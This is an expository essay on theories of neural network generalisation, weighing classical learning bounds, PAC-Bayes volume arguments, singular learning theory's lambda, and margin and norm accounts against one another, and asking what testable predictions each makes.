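Classical learning theory does not assume that the world is simple. If a learner fixes any 1,000 classifiers, however complicated, before seeing 10,000 independent examples, there is a 99% chance that every classifier's training error will be within 2.5 percentage points of its true error. This guarantee holds because the number of classifiers is small. If none suits the task, the learner will see high training errors. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no such guarantee for functions that are individually simple. They argue that the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like an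 established principle.

They also show why the classical guarantee does not simply extend to networks that fit noisy data perfectly. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, even the best classifier has a test error of 10%. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so its test error is at least 10 points higher, however much data it trains on.

The PAC-Bayes bound partly answers their objection, because it does not assume that the target is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the data happen to suit the prior. That is true, but one can check whether they do for a given data set by estimating the volume $P$ of the fitting weights. The estimates from Gaussian processes gave a useful guarantee for handwritten digits and almost none for CIFAR-10. Label noise also weakens the guarantee. With two classes and 10% random errors,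 $\ln(1/P)$ is on average at least 0.325 per example, because the volumes of all labellings add up to 1. The main term of the bound is then typically at least 32.5%, although the best possible error is 10%.

Why $P$ should be large for real tasks remains open. Skalse assumes that simple rules generate real data more often than complicated ones do, and he describes this as an assumption about the world that mathematics cannot establish. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways of defending such an assumption:

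- The world itself may be simple. As a general claim this is hard to test, and one cannot use the success of machine learning as evidence for it and then use it to explain that success.
- The way people collect, sort and label data may leave simple patterns in them. This is plausible for a curated set of photographs but less so for text gathered from the internet.
- Particular kinds of data may have a structure that suits particular networks. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that natural images have characteristic correlations that deep networks can exploit.

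The last approach is the most promising because it can fail in specific cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite later work by Teney and colleagues that found ReLU networks close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data. Such an explanation would have to be worked out one domain at a time and would not yield a general law that simple functions predict well.

### Is "large volume" an explanation?

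Pakman and colleagues object that "as a foundational explanation volume is either tautological or ill-defined". The training set alone does not determine which regions of weight space contain solutions that generalise well, because that depends on the test data and the true labels. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which is a property of the network and its prior.

The tautology objection is correct for a learner that samples at random from the parameters that fit the training data. Suppose 90% of that volume has a test error of 2% and the other 10% has an error of 40%. A random draw then has an average error of 5.8%. Saying that good solutions fill most of the volume restates this average, so it cannot explain it.

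For SGD, the same statement is a hypothesis that could be false, because it implies that SGD generalises for the same reason as guess and check. It is well defined once the test data are fixed, which let Pakman and colleagues measure volume at each test accuracy. An explanation that starts from simplicity bias also depends on the task, because it assumes that simple functions suit real tasks, but this dependence is easier to see.

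Skalse objects to singular learning theory for a different reason. The theory explains generalisation only if one also assumes that the parameter-function map favours simple functions and that a low λ goes with simplicity. But if random weights usually give simple functions, and SGD resembles random sampling, trained networks will usually compute simple functions, and the explanation doesn't need λ.

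His alternative also has gaps. The coding-theorem bound holds for other models with simple maps too, so it cannot explain why networks outperform them. It also covers only functions with finitely many possible outputs. When outputs are real numbers, an exact function often has zero volume, as every function does in the model $a^5+bx^4$. The relevant quantity is then the volume within some tolerance of the function, and λ describes how that volume changes with the tolerance. Still, in principle, anyone who could measure the volume at the relevant tolerance would not need λ.

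Skalse adds that generalisation from unlimited data needs no new theory, since classical results guarantee it for any learner with finite capacity. These results require a number of examples proportional to the capacity divided by the square of the permitted excess error. For a capacity of one million and an excess of 0.1, this is around 100 million examples, ignoring constants. Singular learning theory gives an average-case rate that depends on λ rather than capacity, and λ can be far smaller than the number of weights. This rate is more informative than the classical guarantee if the theory's large-data limit is a good approximation at realistic sample sizes, which is disputed.

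In his interview with AXRP, Murfet suggested that λ may be useful whether or not the explanation succeeds. He points out that the estimate of λ describes how the loss responds to perturbing the weights, which makes sense without any link between SGD and the posterior. If changes in the estimate keep matching changes in a network's internal structure, that would justify using λ as a measuring instrument, and Murfet expects researchers to do so without waiting for a proof.

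### Margins and norms

A rival explanation starts from gradient descent. As Pakman and colleagues recount, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the solution with the largest margin, meaning the boundary furthest from the nearest examples.

This happens because, with cross-entropy loss, an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. If two examples have distances of 1 and 2 and the weight vector has length 10, the closer example pulls about 22,000 times as hard. As the weights grow, only the closest examples matter, and the boundary turns until it can't move further from all of them at once. This explanation doesn't require noise, a temperature or a posterior.

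However, margin and volume are closely related. If the boundary is far from every example, many nearby settings of the weights also classify the examples correctly. Suppose the boundary is a line through the origin of a plane, all inputs have length 1, and the directions that fit the training labels span an arc of 60 degrees. The middle of the arc has the largest margin. If the true direction is equally likely to be anywhere in the arc, the middle is wrong by 15 degrees on average, while a random draw from the arc is wrong by 20. With inputs spread evenly over all directions, the error rates are 8.3% and 11.1%. Gradient descent does better than random sampling here because it finds the middle of the arc that random sampling draws from.

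The bias towards small norms overlaps with the Bayesian account in a similar way, since the smallest-norm solution in linear regression is also the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. Kernel machines, which are linear models with a very large number of fixed features, can also be trained to find the smallest-norm solution. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Belkin and colleagues showing that these machines can fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. In several other kinds of model, test error rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit every example, then falls again as it grows further. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can generalise well after a perfect fit.

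Bartlett and colleagues, as summarised by Sterkenburg and colleagues, explain how a perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless in some linear models. They split the learned function into a smooth part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise. If the spikes are narrow enough, a wrong label changes predictions only for inputs very close to the mislabelled example. This explanation is more concrete than a statement about total volume, though the detailed analysis covers linear regression and networks that behave almost linearly.

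Norms depend on the choice of coordinates, just as description length depends on the choice of language. Suppose two features both equal 1 and a linear model must output 1. The solution with the smallest norm gets half of its output from each feature. If the second feature is measured in units that make it equal 10, the smallest-norm solution gets 99% of its output from that feature. The task is the same, but the model's output will now depend mostly on the second feature when the two disagree. The norm account must therefore also explain why the features and their scales suit the task.

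The theorems that connect norms and margins to error do not fill this gap either. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, they bound the error over a whole class of functions with similar norms, and the bounds are typically too loose to be useful for networks that fit their data perfectly. Beyond linear models, it is also unclear which norm gradient descent keeps small. Pakman and colleagues cite an argument by Arora and colleagues that no explicit penalty alone can reproduce the bias of gradient training. The margin account explains the difference between gradient descent and random sampling better than volume does, but it doesn't explain why random sampling, which favours large margins only to the extent that volume does, already achieves an error below 2% on handwritten digits.

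### Predictions, interventions and forbidden cases

An account that explains generalisation should fit known results, make quantitative predictions in advance, show how researchers can change the outcome, and rule out some outcomes.

Singular learning theory has made successful numerical predictions in small models. The clearest case is the switch between solutions in the toy model of superposition, where the test sampled from the posterior itself. The prediction most relevant to generalisation is that excess loss is roughly $\lambda/n$, so it should fall tenfold when the number of examples, $n$, rises tenfold. If the excess loss only halved, one could still fit the formula by letting $\lambda$ grow fivefold. The formula therefore explains the learning curve only if an independent measurement of $\lambda$ agrees with the value the curve implies.

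That comparison is difficult at present. Murfet told AXRP in 2024 that the absolute values of λ estimated for language models were most likely wrong, although he trusted their changes more. He also said that researchers had not systematically worked out how the error in Watanabe's theorems relates to the test error of networks trained with SGD. The theory can make a more modest prediction when training could move next to either of two similar solutions, one with a lower loss and the other with a lower λ. It predicts which solution has more posterior probability, and researchers can check whether SGD moves to the same one. Murfet expects this comparison to be much harder for solutions far apart in weight space, because the whole path of training matters.

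The volume account's quantitative predictions have been better. Functions sampled from a Gaussian process had nearly the same error as trained networks at telling odd digits from even ones. But the gaps were much larger with few examples or noisy labels, so this success depends on the task. The predictions also required a separate calculation for each data set and did not come from a general relation between volume and accuracy.

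Of the interventions, weakening the simplicity bias of tanh networks is the most directly relevant to generalisation. The experiment supports the claim that a simplicity bias helps when the target is simple. It does not show that real targets are simple, although similar results on images suggest they are at least partly simple. Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets instead tests the link between λ and training, and learning speed could also explain its results.

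The margin account also has some support from an intervention. Peleg and Hein improved SGD's accuracy by starting from smaller weights, which left the prior over classifications unchanged. This fits the idea that training needs a useful gradient to keep moving the boundary away from the examples.

Taken literally, the claim that SGD samples from the posterior rules out a great deal. Vaintrob points out that networks learning modular addition sometimes memorise even though a generalising solution exists, and concludes that SGD differs substantially from sampling. Skalse replies that the memorising solution has some posterior probability, so it should appear occasionally, and asks whether its frequency differs from the prediction.

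Whether a memorising network is evidence against exact sampling from the posterior depends on how improbable the posterior makes it. Suppose both solutions fit 1,000 examples equally well and the memorising one's λ is higher by 10. If the constant terms in their free energies are similar, the odds against memorising are $10^{30}$ to 1, and a single memorising network would be strong evidence against exact sampling. A large difference in the constant terms could reverse these odds, so the test requires estimates of both free energies, without which one can call any outcome a rare draw.

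The claim that SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler rules out much less, unless its supporters state in advance how large a departure would count against it. Claims about simplicity have the same weakness. Modular addition is simple by one measure and complex by another, so a simplicity bias can seem to be confirmed whether or not a network learns it. To test the claim, researchers would have to choose a complexity measure first, rank a set of new tasks by it, and then see whether networks need more examples to learn the more complex tasks.
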